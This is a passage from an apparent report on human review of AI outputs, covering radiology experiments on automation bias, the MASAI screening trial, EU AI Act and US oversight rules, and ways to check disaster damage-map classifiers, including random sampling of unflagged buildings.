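Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, showed 227 radiologists chest X-rays drawn from 324 past patients. Most of the radiologists came from companies that read scans remotely for US healthcare providers. Depending on the round, they saw the X-ray alone or with the AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, or both. They used a slider to rate how likely each abnormality was, and decided whether to recommend treatment or follow-up.

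The main results cover two broad findings: cloudy areas in the lungs, and abnormalities of the heart and central chest. The reference labels came from five chest specialists, and an abnormality counted as present if the average of their probability estimates was above 50%.

The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, and the best possible combination of a radiologist's own estimate with the AI's would have been more accurate than 86% of them. When the radiologists saw the AI's probability, their estimates moved closer to it, and the average gap shrank by 18%.

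The AI's probabilities had no significant effect on radiologists' average error and slowed them down by about 4%. Clinical history, which the AI didn't have, reduced their error by 4%.

This average combines gains and losses. Radiologists improved when the AI gave a near-zero probability of an abnormality, but got worse when it gave a probability in the middle of the range. The AI's advice also helped radiologists who were unsure and worsened the performance of those who were otherwise confident that the abnormality was absent.

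### Testing the weight that radiologists gave the AI

Agarwal and colleagues compared each radiologist's judgements of the same X-rays with and without the AI's probability to find out how radiologists used it. Thirty-three radiologists read 60 patients' X-rays four times, at least two weeks apart so that they would forget the earlier advice. Another 35 read 50 patients' X-rays first without AI and then with it.

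The researchers used the reference labels to work out what probability each pair of estimates justified. They then asked which weights would best reproduce what the radiologists actually reported. The calculation uses odds, where a probability of 20% means odds of 1 to 4:

log(final odds) = *d* × log(own odds) + *b* × log(AI factor)

The AI factor is the number by which the AI's output should multiply the odds. A radiologist who weighs everything correctly has *b* = *d* = 1. In the best-fitting model, *d* was 0.88 and *b* was only 0.26.

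Suppose a radiologist puts the probability of an abnormality at 20%, and the AI's output should multiply the odds by nine. The odds should then rise from 1:4 to 9:4, which is a probability of 69%. With the estimated weights, the radiologist's probability rises only to 34%.

Agarwal's team calls this automation neglect. It wastes good advice, but it cannot by itself explain why radiologists got worse, because a person who adjusts too little toward the right answer still ends up closer to it.

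#### Counting the same evidence twice

The harm comes from a second mistake, treating the AI as an independent opinion. Its output is based on the same X-ray the radiologist reads, so it partly repeats what the radiologist has already seen.

An invented case shows how this can move a radiologist's estimate in the wrong direction. An abnormality occurs in 10% of patients. A radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the probability at 50%, while the AI gives 30%. Because 30% is higher than the usual 10%, it looks like new evidence of disease, which would multiply the odds by nearly four. A radiologist with the estimated weights moves up to 59%. But the AI's 30% reflects the same shadow. If 40% of patients with this pair of estimates turn out to have the abnormality, the radiologist should have moved down to 40%.

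A model that included this mistake fitted the data far better than two models without it, and was the only one that reproduced the harm from uncertain predictions. The mistake would move the radiologist's judgment in the wrong direction in about 22% of readings, and in those readings the AI's advice did increase the error.

Encouraging people to rely more on an AI would not solve this, and could make some of their judgements worse. If the radiologist in the example gave the AI's 30% its full weight (*b* = 1) but still counted the shadow twice, the estimate would rise to about 79%.

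Damage reviewers could easily make the same mistake, because the reviewer and the classifier usually work from one image. If both suspect damage because of the same dark stain on a roof, the classifier's flag adds less evidence than a photograph from another angle would. Nobody has tested this on damage maps. Many of these maps show only a category, which gives the reviewer even less to weigh.

### Leaving a case to the AI or to the radiologist

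Agarwal and colleagues compared the AI alone, the radiologist alone, and the radiologist with AI. When the AI's probability was near zero, the AI alone did better than a radiologist who could see its output, because the radiologist only partly adjusted their estimate towards it. When the AI was uncertain, the radiologist did better without its output, because radiologists who saw it tended to count the same evidence twice. Seeing the output did not save time.

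The best policy therefore rarely assigned a case to a radiologist with AI. It divided most cases between the AI alone and a radiologist alone, depending on the cost of a missed diagnosis. The researchers valued the radiologist's time at $10 per patient. For lung opacity, the AI decided almost every case if a miss cost less than $100. If a miss was expensive enough, radiologists took part in 51% of cases, mostly without seeing the AI's output. The policy would have assigned many more cases to a radiologist with AI if radiologists had correctly combined the AI's output with their own judgment.

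This is a strong result because the participants were professionals who were as accurate as the doctors who had originally read the X-rays. They had also seen 50 worked examples of the AI's output and a summary of its record. But "accuracy" means agreement with five specialists. If the specialists and the AI misread the same faint shadow, the error would count as correct, as can happen with damage labels. The findings held when the researchers tried several other reference standards, including one that used only clear-cut cases. The AI dates from 2019, and a better one would change how many cases belong to each side.

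Experience helped less here than it had with the mammograms. About 48% of the radiologists improved with AI. Yu and colleagues (2024), whom Agarwal's team cites, found that neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted who would improve. Martin (2026), also cited there, found larger gains among radiologists who judged their own accuracy well. Recognizing when they are likely to be wrong may do more than experience to help radiologists use good advice.

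### Two years of use in a hospital system

Both experiments ended after a limited number of images. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists in a US hospital system that was introducing an AI tool for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs. The data cover more than 100,000 scans.

Radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's positive findings at first and 12% by the second year. They may have learned that the AI was usually right, or they may have stopped checking so carefully. Agreement rates alone can't show which explanation is right, because that requires knowing which findings were correct. Patient mortality did not change, which is somewhat reassuring, but a modest number of misread scans might not show up in mortality figures.

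Over the whole period, radiologists agreed with 84% of the AI's positive findings and 97% of its negative ones. The second figure is a poor measure of how well they checked, since most negative findings are right when clots are uncommon. Individual radiologists varied widely, from rejecting half of the positive findings to accepting nearly all of them. Women were six percentage points less likely than men to override the AI.

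A damage reviewer who works on a few storms a year would not gain this kind of experience with a classifier, and would probably be using a retrained version each time.

### MASAI: one reader or two

European breast screening programmes usually have two radiologists read each mammogram. In Germany the two work independently, and a consensus conference may settle doubtful cases, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. The radiologists read hundreds of images a week, most with no sign of cancer, so the low-prevalence effect is a risk. They are also too few to do all this reading comfortably.

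The Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested whether AI could select which mammograms need a second reader. The AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, one radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI.

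The final results appeared in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026). They cover women screened in 2021 and 2022 and followed for two years. The table adds counts from ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026). Interval cancers are cancers diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last screening.

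| | With AI | Two readers, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists in the AI group did 44% fewer readings. If every mammogram has at least one reader, this means that about 12% had two.

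#### The interval cancers

The trial mainly tested whether cutting so much reading would cause more cancers to be missed. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept an interval cancer rate up to 20% higher than the control group's. The observed rate was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial met its target because the upper end of that interval was just below the 20% limit.

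The 12% difference in interval cancers could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.41), so it does not show that AI reduces them. ecancer and Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* both present it as a reduction, which is a stronger claim than the statistics support. The same caution applies to the lower count of aggressive cancer types (43 compared with 59), which Gommers and colleagues report only descriptively.

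Sensitivity rose significantly, but it depends on the total number of cancers doctors found. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening and 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the extra cancers would therefore not have been diagnosed within two years if screening had missed them. The next screening would probably have found some of them, and others might never have harmed the woman. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* takes the more favourable view, because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Later screening rounds should help to settle this, because the AI group should have fewer cancers left to find if early detection is working.

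### How the programme can gain when readers are swayed

MASAI's radiologists could see the AI's output, so wrong advice could have misled them as it misled those in Dratsch's study. The trial compared two complete screening procedures, so its results already include any cancers that radiologists overlooked because of a low score. A rough calculation shows why there need not be many such cancers.

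Of every 1,000 cancers that two radiologists would find without AI, the version of the AI that MASAI used would give about 871 a score of 10. Two radiologists would still read those, and one would read the other 129. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* reports that 30% of the low-scoring cancers (21 of 69) had been picked out by only one of the two radiologists. At that rate, about 39 of the 129 would be cancers that only one of two radiologists picks out, and a single reader would miss about half of those, or 20.

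If a low score swayed that reader as badly as in the experiment AuntMinnie describes, where sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%, the reader would find only 60 of the remaining 109 cancers. The total loss under this pessimistic assumption would be 69 cancers in 1,000, or 7%, while MASAI found 29% more cancers overall.

Reliance also helps when the advice is right. In Dratsch's experiment, 30% of the suggestions after the training set were wrong, but in screening fewer than 1% of women have cancer, so a radiologist who accepts a low score is nearly always right. A high score triggers a second reading where cancer is most likely. The women among those 69 would still be worse off than under the old system, and a programme that looked only at its totals would miss them.

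The trial cannot show how much of the gain came from sending high-scoring mammograms to two readers and how much from the marks on the images. It also did not test removing the radiologist entirely, since a radiologist read every mammogram.

Some programmes hide the AI's result from radiologists so that it can't sway them. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the ScreenTrustCAD trial, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's score. A case with a high enough score went to the consensus conference even if neither radiologist had flagged it. Dembrower and colleagues found this better than conventional reading. This method keeps the radiologists' first judgements independent, but two people still have to read every mammogram.

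### What damage reviewers would need

An agency couldn't simply copy MASAI's rule by assigning one reviewer to buildings with a low damage score and two to the rest. The rule works because a low score reliably means a low chance of cancer, which developers can check on thousands of earlier mammograms. MASAI used one type of mammography machine and one AI system, while drone images vary much more, as the shrunken file from Dekle Beach showed.

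Screening also has a fairly stable population. Doctors diagnosed cancer in about 7 or 8 of every 1,000 women in each group of the trial, while the share of damaged buildings differs greatly between disasters. Even in screening, a newer version of the same AI gave a top score to 93.5% of detected cancers, up from 87.1%, and researchers could measure that change on old cases. In a new kind of disaster, such as the Nepal floods on which one classifier failed, a low score could be almost no evidence that a building is undamaged.

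MASAI's radiologists were moderately to highly experienced, and two of them read each of the riskiest images. The published workflow in Florida has no second reader. The volunteers in Venezuela checked each area several times, but only after software had flagged it, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two radiologists who read independently. More reviewers would probably help, because Manzini's committee changed many labels after a first review, but each reviewer would need to judge the buildings without seeing the others' answers.

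The follow-up may be the hardest part of the trial to reproduce for damage maps. A woman with a missed cancer usually returns to a doctor, so the trial can count her. Responders who visit only flagged buildings cannot count the damaged ones that the map missed. The closest equivalent to an interval cancer would be a request for help or an insurance claim for a building that the map had marked intact. An agency could count these within weeks instead of two years, though it would miss people who had left, had no insurance or did not ask for help. The agency would also have to exclude damage from later storms.

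## What the law requires of human oversight

The MASAI researchers decided in advance how large a rise in interval cancers they would accept. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems but sets no comparable limit on the errors a reviewer may let through.

### The overseer in Article 14

The Act divides duties between the provider, which develops a system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. Article 14 mainly concerns the provider, who must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider can build safeguards into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. The current text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires that the people overseeing the system be "enabled, as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things. The article does not mention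 damage maps, so the second column below is an interpretation.

| What the overseer must be able to do | What this could mean for a damage map |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance | Know which pixel sizes and disasters the classifier learned from, and notice when a new image is far outside them |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Know that a coloured label can sway one's reading of a roof |
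| Interpret the output correctly | Know that "no damage" means none visible from above |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Withhold the map, or change individual labels |
| Intervene in the system or stop it safely | Halt the run before it produces a map |

The Texas group's decision at Dekle Beach is a good example of the first and fourth abilities. The power to stop the system matters less here, because a classifier finishes its map within minutes. By the time someone notices a mistake, responders may already have copied the file, so the agency would need a way to recall it.

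The clause on automation bias requires awareness of a possible tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying" on a system's output, but it does not require any particular result. The reviewer in the invented town, who accepted 46% of the wrong labels, could have been fully aware of automation bias. Awareness may not change much, either. In Sandia's letter task, a warning about missed targets had little measurable effect.

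Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, question whether the Act should require awareness of automation bias instead of regulating the risk itself. They also object that the Act makes providers responsible for this awareness, although some causes of the bias arise in the deployer's workplace. A software company cannot control, for example, how many buildings an agency expects one reviewer to check in an hour. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that technical standards under the Act should draw on research into how people work with AI, and that both providers and deployers should be accountable.

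Article 14 has a clause on over-reliance but none on under-reliance. The first ability it lists, understanding the system's capacities, partly addresses under-reliance, because a reviewer with that understanding should know when to accept the system's labels. But training that dwells on over-reliance could make a reviewer reject too many correct labels.

Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the deployer has its own duty to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Authority over a damage map would have to include the power to withhold it, which the Florida data manager had. Support could reasonably include access to the images and enough time to review them. The provision sets no test of competence and no minimum time per case.

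Article 14 sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, for example by their faces. A deployer may not act on such an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. This rule does not cover damage maps, so one reviewer is enough for them.

### Whether a damage map is "high-risk"

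These duties apply only to high-risk systems. Annex III of the Act lists the uses that make a system high-risk, and point 5(d) includes dispatching emergency first response services or setting priorities for dispatching them. Systems with these uses are included because, according to a recital reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, they make decisions in situations that are very critical for people's life, health and property.

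Damage triage is by definition close to the uses covered by point 5(d). The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain how the Commission interprets that point, but they are not binding and do not discuss maps of damaged buildings. They count search and rescue organisations among the possible first response services. Under the guidelines, a system that predicts where help will be needed falls under point 5(d) only if its specific purpose is to decide when or where to dispatch those services.

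On that reading, a map that ranks streets for search teams on the first night is very probably within point 5(d). A map of the same streets made a month later to estimate rubble or plan reconstruction is outside it, even if the software and labels are identical, because nobody is dispatching first responders.

The later map could still be high-risk under point 5(a), which covers systems that evaluate whether a person is eligible for essential public assistance. A damage label that helps decide a family's emergency housing grant might therefore qualify. The examples in the European Commission's *Essential Services* include software that only flags benefit applications for a case handler to investigate, because the flag affects who faces delay or refusal.

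#### Maps between dispatch and planning

Many damage maps label buildings but do not rank streets or recommend where teams should go, leaving that decision to a commander. The Commission's examples support different conclusions about such maps.

For example, a wildfire system that recommends how to allocate staff is high-risk even though people make the decisions. Another system interprets weather data before a probable emergency to help position firefighters. It comes under point 5(d) but is exempt, because its task is preparatory and human analysts and the commander will evaluate and confirm the result. A system that shows a commander casualties' locations and body temperatures is also exempt, because it provides facts without evaluating them for triage.

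A building label differs from the casualty display because "major damage" is the classifier's judgement, whereas body temperature is a measurement. The weather example is a better argument for exemption, particularly if analysts check every building before the commander sees the map. But the system in that example works before the emergency, while a damage map arrives when people may already be trapped. Microsoft's team calls its maps "prioritization aids", and a provider that did the same in the EU would also find it harder to argue that its maps play no part in setting priorities.

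Under the draft guidelines, a system's intended purpose determines whether it is on the list, and a provider cannot get an exemption simply by requiring human involvement. Human review can only help to show that the system's task is narrow or preparatory.

A provider could claim the exemption on its own assessment by arguing that analysts will confirm the labels, and so avoid the rules on what those analysts must be able to do. If the analysts then approve nearly every label, the exemption depends on a check that hardly takes place. The Commission could reduce this risk in the final guidelines by asking for evidence that the confirmation catches errors.

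A system's purpose can also change after release. The provider defines what the system is for, but an agency may use a map made for planning to dispatch crews. Article 25 of the Act partly deals with this, because an organisation that changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. An emergency office could take on these duties during a flood without realising it.

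### When the duties begin

The Act's high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026. In July 2026 the EU delayed them because technical standards were late and countries were slow to set up their national authorities. It did so through the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that Articles 14 and 26 now apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027. Until then, neither article binds anyone who reviews a damage map.

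A system already in service on that date comes under the rules only if its design later changes significantly. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces an exception for systems intended for public authorities, whose providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A civil protection agency that adopts a damage-mapping system in 2027 could therefore use it for almost three years without meeting Article 14. It is unclear whether training a new model for each disaster, as HASTE does, would count as a significant change and end that period early.

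### US federal agencies

In the United States, the main rules for federal agencies are in memorandum M-25-21, which the White House Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. It classes AI as "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. Agencies had a year to put minimum practices in place for such systems, including testing before use, an impact assessment, continued monitoring, training and assessment for operators, and human oversight suited to the use. Where practicable, the system must also have a fail-safe.

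The EU test starts from the purpose for which the provider offers the system, while the US test depends on how much the agency's decision rests on the output. The US test could therefore treat buildings on the same damage map differently. If an analyst assesses a building independently and then compares the result with the classifier's label, the label is arguably not the principal basis for the agency's decision, but if nobody examines the building in the imagery, the label may be the only basis.

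FEMA's damage model produces maps of the second kind, at least in part, since people reviewed only some of its labels after Hurricane Ian. They may have checked the doubtful cases carefully, or they may have checked very little. If a label leads to a payment or a refusal without anyone looking at the house, the case for calling the model high-impact is strong. If the label only helps FEMA decide which area to inspect first, whether the model is high-impact depends on how much a delayed inspection affects people's safety.

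The memorandum covers only federal agencies, so it did not apply to the state and local teams at the 2026 exercise in Florida or to the university researchers who ran CLARKE there. For them, ordinary negligence law may be the closest thing to an oversight rule.

### Could unreviewed labels be negligent misrepresentation?

In their paper on the exercise, Manzini and colleagues write that releasing CLARKE's output without human oversight "may be a form of negligent misrepresentation" and that developers may be liable for the harm that follows. Emergency managers expect a certain accuracy from the maps, and the developers have neither corrected nor restricted that expectation.

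Engineers and emergency-management researchers make this argument, citing a law textbook but no court decision about a damage map. In the United States, a person who sues for negligent misrepresentation generally has to show that someone supplied false information for others to act on, failed to take reasonable care over it, and caused loss because the others justifiably relied on it. The details vary between states.

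Some of this fits an unreviewed damage map well. Developers supply the labels for others to act on, and some labels are wrong. A group that knows its road classifier fails on divided roads but releases the map unchecked would find it hard to claim that it took care.

Justifiable reliance is harder to establish. A manager who attended the group's training and heard about those failures may have had good reason to doubt the map, but someone who only opened it in the incident command's shared store would have had no such reason. Clear warnings on the file could therefore weaken a claim. Texas A&M is also a public university, and US states protect public bodies from many lawsuits of this kind.

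The argument also does not establish that any review would be enough. The published workflow has no measured standard for the check, so a court would have to decide how a reasonably careful reviewer would check several hundred roofs when managers want the map within the hour.

### Green's criticism

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) examined 41 policies that rely on people to oversee software used by governments. He argues that these policies have two flaws. First, people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect, such as recognising when an algorithm is wrong. Second, because the policies assume that people can do this, oversight makes faulty systems look acceptable and lets agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the harm those systems cause.

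The evidence on image review only partly supports the first point. People at Dekle Beach recognised that a whole map had failed, and the Swedish screening programme found more cancers when radiologists could see the AI's output. Green's doubts are more convincing when the error is a single damaged house labelled intact, because radiologists and Sandia's participants both overlooked many targets that the software had missed. A law that relies on reviewers to find such errors may require something that most of them cannot reliably do.

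In the CURSE paper, Manzini and colleagues write that drone pilots and the data manager are responsible for ensuring that the outputs show none of the known failures, but neither knows enough about the other's work to do this. At the exercise, the data manager was also one of the developers, so the duty stayed with people who could change the classifier. Once an outside employee takes over the check, that person could be blamed for missing an error that the developers introduced and the agency left no time to find.

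One reply to Green is that a duty of oversight can be made testable. An agency would have to measure what share of wrong labels its reviewers catch, for instance in drills with planted errors, and show the result before relying on the reviewers. This is largely a version of Green's own proposal. He wants agencies to justify their use of an algorithm, support any planned human oversight with empirical evidence, and submit the justification for public review before they adopt the system.

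The agency would also have to count how many correct labels its reviewers change, and report false alarms and missed damage separately. It would then have to act on the results. If reviewers caught only a third of missed damage, for example, the agency might have to send teams to a sample of unflagged streets, or stop using the map to rule streets out.

Neither EU nor US law requires a test of how many software errors human reviewers catch. Article 15 of the AI Act makes providers declare how accurate a high-risk system is, but not how accurate the person checking it is. Articles 14 and 26 require overseers to be aware, competent and able to intervene, but do not require anyone to count the errors they catch. The US memorandum comes slightly closer because it calls for operators to be assessed as well as trained, but it sets no catch rate and leaves the form of the assessment to each agency.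 Both legal systems allow such a test. The technical standards still being written for the AI Act could include one, and FEMA could adopt one for its own analysts without a new law.

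## Which checking arrangements work

An agency that counted its reviewers' errors could compare ways of organising the check. The table shows five for the invented town of 1,000 buildings, where the classifier flags 125 buildings and misses 20 damaged ones among the other 875. The times assume ten seconds of review per building.

| Arrangement | Error it is meant to reduce | Time | Use on damage images |
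|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer judges each building before seeing its label | Accepting a wrong label of either kind | 2 h 47 min for all 1,000 | No test |
| Map shows the classifier's confidence | Accepting doubtful labels and rejecting sound ones | Almost none | No test of its effect on reviewers |
| A person checks the labels with the lowest confidence | Errors the classifier is unsure about | 8 min for 50 | No test |
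| A person checks a random sample of "intact" labels | Undetected missed damage | 17 min for 100 | Microsoft samples whole maps to estimate their accuracy |
| Agency runs a drill with planted errors | Careless approval | 2 h 26 min for 875, before any disaster | No test |

Ten seconds is a guess, but the two seconds or less that the Texas group's students typically took was probably too short.

### Judging before the label appears

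Software can hide a label until the reviewer has entered a judgement. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this and two similar designs with 199 people, using photographs of meals. Participants had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and choose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI gave advice that was right three times in four.

Two designs showed the AI's advice and an explanation immediately, and one of them also showed a confidence figure when the AI was unsure. Three others tried to make people think first. One had participants answer before seeing the advice, one made them wait 30 seconds for it, and one made them click to see it.

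| | Advice shown at once | Think-first designs | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient when the advice was wrong | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Followed the wrong advice | 64% | 48% | – |
| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 56% | 57% | 42% |

The think-first designs reduced over-reliance, but people with no AI still did much better on the questions where the advice was wrong. Overall accuracy barely changed. A quarter of the questions came with wrong advice, so we can infer that accuracy on the rest fell from about 72% to 67%, which cancelled most of the gain on the wrong-advice questions. The three think-first designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not show that making a first judgement works better than a 30-second wait. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, and a reviewer who dislikes such a feature may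 switch it off.

In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested the effect of judging an image before seeing the AI's output. Nineteen veterinary radiologists examined X-rays of 40 dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's output with the image, and eight saw it only after recording a provisional answer. The reference labels came from the majority view of 10 to 13 other radiologists.

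The radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's advice hardly used it. They changed 70 of 10,560 answers, and revised only 5% of those that conflicted with the AI. Their accuracy was 90%, compared with 91% for the other group and 94% for the AI alone. Both groups spent about 190 seconds per image on average, so the extra step did not clearly add time.

The benefit and the loss show up separately on the findings that radiologists were least likely to dispute:

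| | Output shown with the image | Answer recorded first |
|---|---|---|
| Correct when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |
| Accepted the AI's false alarms | 41% | 36% |
| Overlooked findings the AI had missed | 27% | 25% |

With so few radiologists, all these differences could be due to chance. If they were real, answering first would improve overall accuracy only when the AI was right less than two thirds of the time. With a classifier that is right on 93.5% of buildings, as in the invented town, reviewers would get about 92% right by answering first and 94% by seeing the label from the start. The improvement from answering first was smaller for misses than for false alarms, although searching first reduced misses in Kunar's cancer experiment.

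Studies of other kinds of decisions give mixed results on whether it helps people to think first, before seeing the AI's advice. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, asked people to judge defendants' guilt from witness statements. Wrong AI advice reduced accuracy more when people saw it before judging. But *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people assessing psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three designs that asked people to think first did not reduce bias from AI recommendations.

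Morrison's damage experiment cannot show whether reviewers should judge images before seeing the classifier's answer, because every participant did so. For now, judging first makes most sense when the classifier may be poor, as after an unfamiliar kind of disaster. It also leaves a record of the reviewer's first answer, which can be compared with the final one. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) describes a method that counts four outcomes: people keep or abandon a right answer when the advice is wrong, and keep or correct a wrong answer when the advice is right.

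### Displaying confidence

A map could show "destroyed, 55%" instead of "destroyed", so that the reviewer knows which labels to doubt. In the meal experiment, the design with a confidence figure did not differ significantly from the one with an explanation alone. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, cite two experiments in which people decided whether two photographs showed the same face. People performed no better with similarity scores than with a plain "match" or "mismatch", though in one experiment the plain answers biased their responses more.

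*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which information about uncertainty affected over-reliance on language models. However, a confidence score can help only if it is low where the classifier is wrong. If a classifier's output for a house depends partly on the neighbouring houses, it could label a flattened house on an intact street as undamaged with high confidence, which would discourage the reviewer from looking.

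### Sending low-confidence cases to people

An agency can also use the confidence scores to divide the work, accepting high-confidence labels and having people judge the rest. Two recent studies tested this on written questions and found very different results.

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), an AI and paid online raters checked 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini model for factual errors. The AI was right on 87.7% of them, and the raters' majority vote on 80.6%. On the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the raters were right on 71.3% and the AI on 60.5%. Using the raters' answers for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised total accuracy to 89.3%.

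The researchers then compared different ways of helping raters check the low-confidence sentences. Showing only search results and selected quotations raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, accuracy was 64.0% with this evidence and 61.5% without help, a difference that was not significant. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% when the AI was right, but made raters significantly less accurate than unaided raters when it was wrong. Showing a verdict with a confidence score also significantly reduced accuracy when the AI was wrong. Showing a verdict alone did not, although this does not prove that the score caused the harm. With the evidence-only display and a majority vote, the combined system reached 91.3% accuracy.

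The benefit did not last once the pool of raters had gained practice. Unaided accuracy on the whole set rose from 75.1% to 82.7%, evidence no longer helped significantly, and the display with reasoning, verdict and confidence lowered accuracy. An experienced damage reviewer might likewise do better with a clear pair of before-and-after images than with a label and its justification, but nobody has compared the two on damage maps.

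*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested the same division on harder and more varied questions, including science problems, long texts and the detection of deception. The AI, GPT-5-mini, answered 68.9% correctly and the human majority 49.9%. Sending low-confidence questions to people raised overall accuracy by 0.4 points, but the study was far too small to distinguish this gain from chance. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of questions, which limited how much even perfect routing could help. The AI's confidence also predicted poorly which questions those were, and on the deception questions it did not predict them at all.

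The team also showed people the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, for the questions it was least confident about. Human accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, barely above the AI's 37.7%. The gain was 17.4 points where the AI's answer was right and 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the second gain was not statistically significant. About two thirds of the overall gain came from questions the AI had answered correctly. Xu and colleagues take this as evidence of over-reliance, and found that people favoured the first suggestion even when the second was right. Still, people were no less accurate with the wrong suggestions than without any.

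A list of likely answers should help most when there are many categories. Desmond, Ashktorab and colleagues (2021), in *Increasing the Speed and Accuracy of Data Labeling*, asked 54 people to sort customer messages into 21 categories, and showed some of them the AI's five most likely choices first. Those shown the choices were faster and 6% more accurate than those without help. Two suggestions would exclude only two of the four levels on the Joint Damage Scale, and neither option on a map that distinguishes only "damaged" from "intact".

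The different results fit a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone. As Jain and colleagues summarise it, people working with AI often do worse than the better of the two alone. The combination is more likely to do better when the people are more accurate than the AI to begin with, or when the AI does only part of the task. Jain's raters were more accurate than the AI on the cases they received, while Xu's were less accurate.

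Before sending low-confidence damage labels to reviewers, an agency needs to know whether the reviewers judge those buildings more accurately than the classifier does. They might when shadows confused the classifier, but probably not when the whole image was blurred. In the chest X-ray experiment, radiologists did better on the cases the AI was uncertain about when they didn't see its output, so perhaps reviewers should judge low-confidence buildings with the labels hidden.

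### Random checks of "intact" labels

Reviewers who check only flagged buildings will miss damaged ones that the classifier confidently calls intact. Also checking a random sample of the unflagged buildings gives each of them the same chance of review.

Suppose a reviewer in the invented town draws 100 of the 875 unflagged buildings. On average the sample contains 2.3 of the 20 missed ones, so it corrects very little. It may also contain none. The chance that the first damaged building stays out of the sample is 775/875, the chance that the second also stays out is then 774/874, and so on for all 20:

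775/875 × 774/874 × … × 756/856 ≈ 0.09

The reviewer has about a 9% chance of finding nothing wrong, even though 20 damaged buildings are missing from the list of flags. Cutting that chance to 5% would take a sample of about 120 buildings, or 20 minutes' work.

Even if a random sample of 100 unflagged buildings contains no damaged ones, there may be some among the rest. At 95% confidence, the highest plausible error rate is roughly 3 divided by the sample size, or 3% here. The exact calculation for all 875 unflagged buildings allows up to 24 missed ones, or 2.7%. If the classifier correctly flagged 80 damaged buildings, its recall could then be anywhere from 77% (80 of 104) to 100%. Emergency managers should therefore be told "up to about 3% of the unflagged buildings may be damaged", not "we checked and found no errors".

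Finding a few errors also leaves the total very uncertain. If two of the 100 sampled buildings are damaged, the number damaged among all 875 could plausibly be from two to about 60.

#### Why low-confidence checks cannot replace the sample

Checking the least certain labels will usually find more errors per hour than checking a random sample. Suppose the 50 least certain labels among the 875 unflagged buildings include eight of the 20 damaged buildings the classifier missed. A reviewer could find all eight in about eight minutes, whereas the random sample would probably find two or three in 17 minutes.

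But the reviewer can't reliably use those eight errors to estimate how many there are among the other 825 buildings. Assuming the same 16% error rate everywhere would give an estimate of 140 missed buildings, and assuming that all the confident labels were correct would give eight, when the true number is 20. Now suppose an unfamiliar roof type leads the classifier to overlook 80 damaged buildings with high confidence instead of 12. The low-confidence check would still find eight errors, because it would include none of those 80 buildings. A random sample of 100 would contain about ten damaged buildings, enough to reveal the problem.

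A reviewer with time for both checks should keep their results separate, because only the random sample can be used to estimate how many damaged buildings the map has missed.

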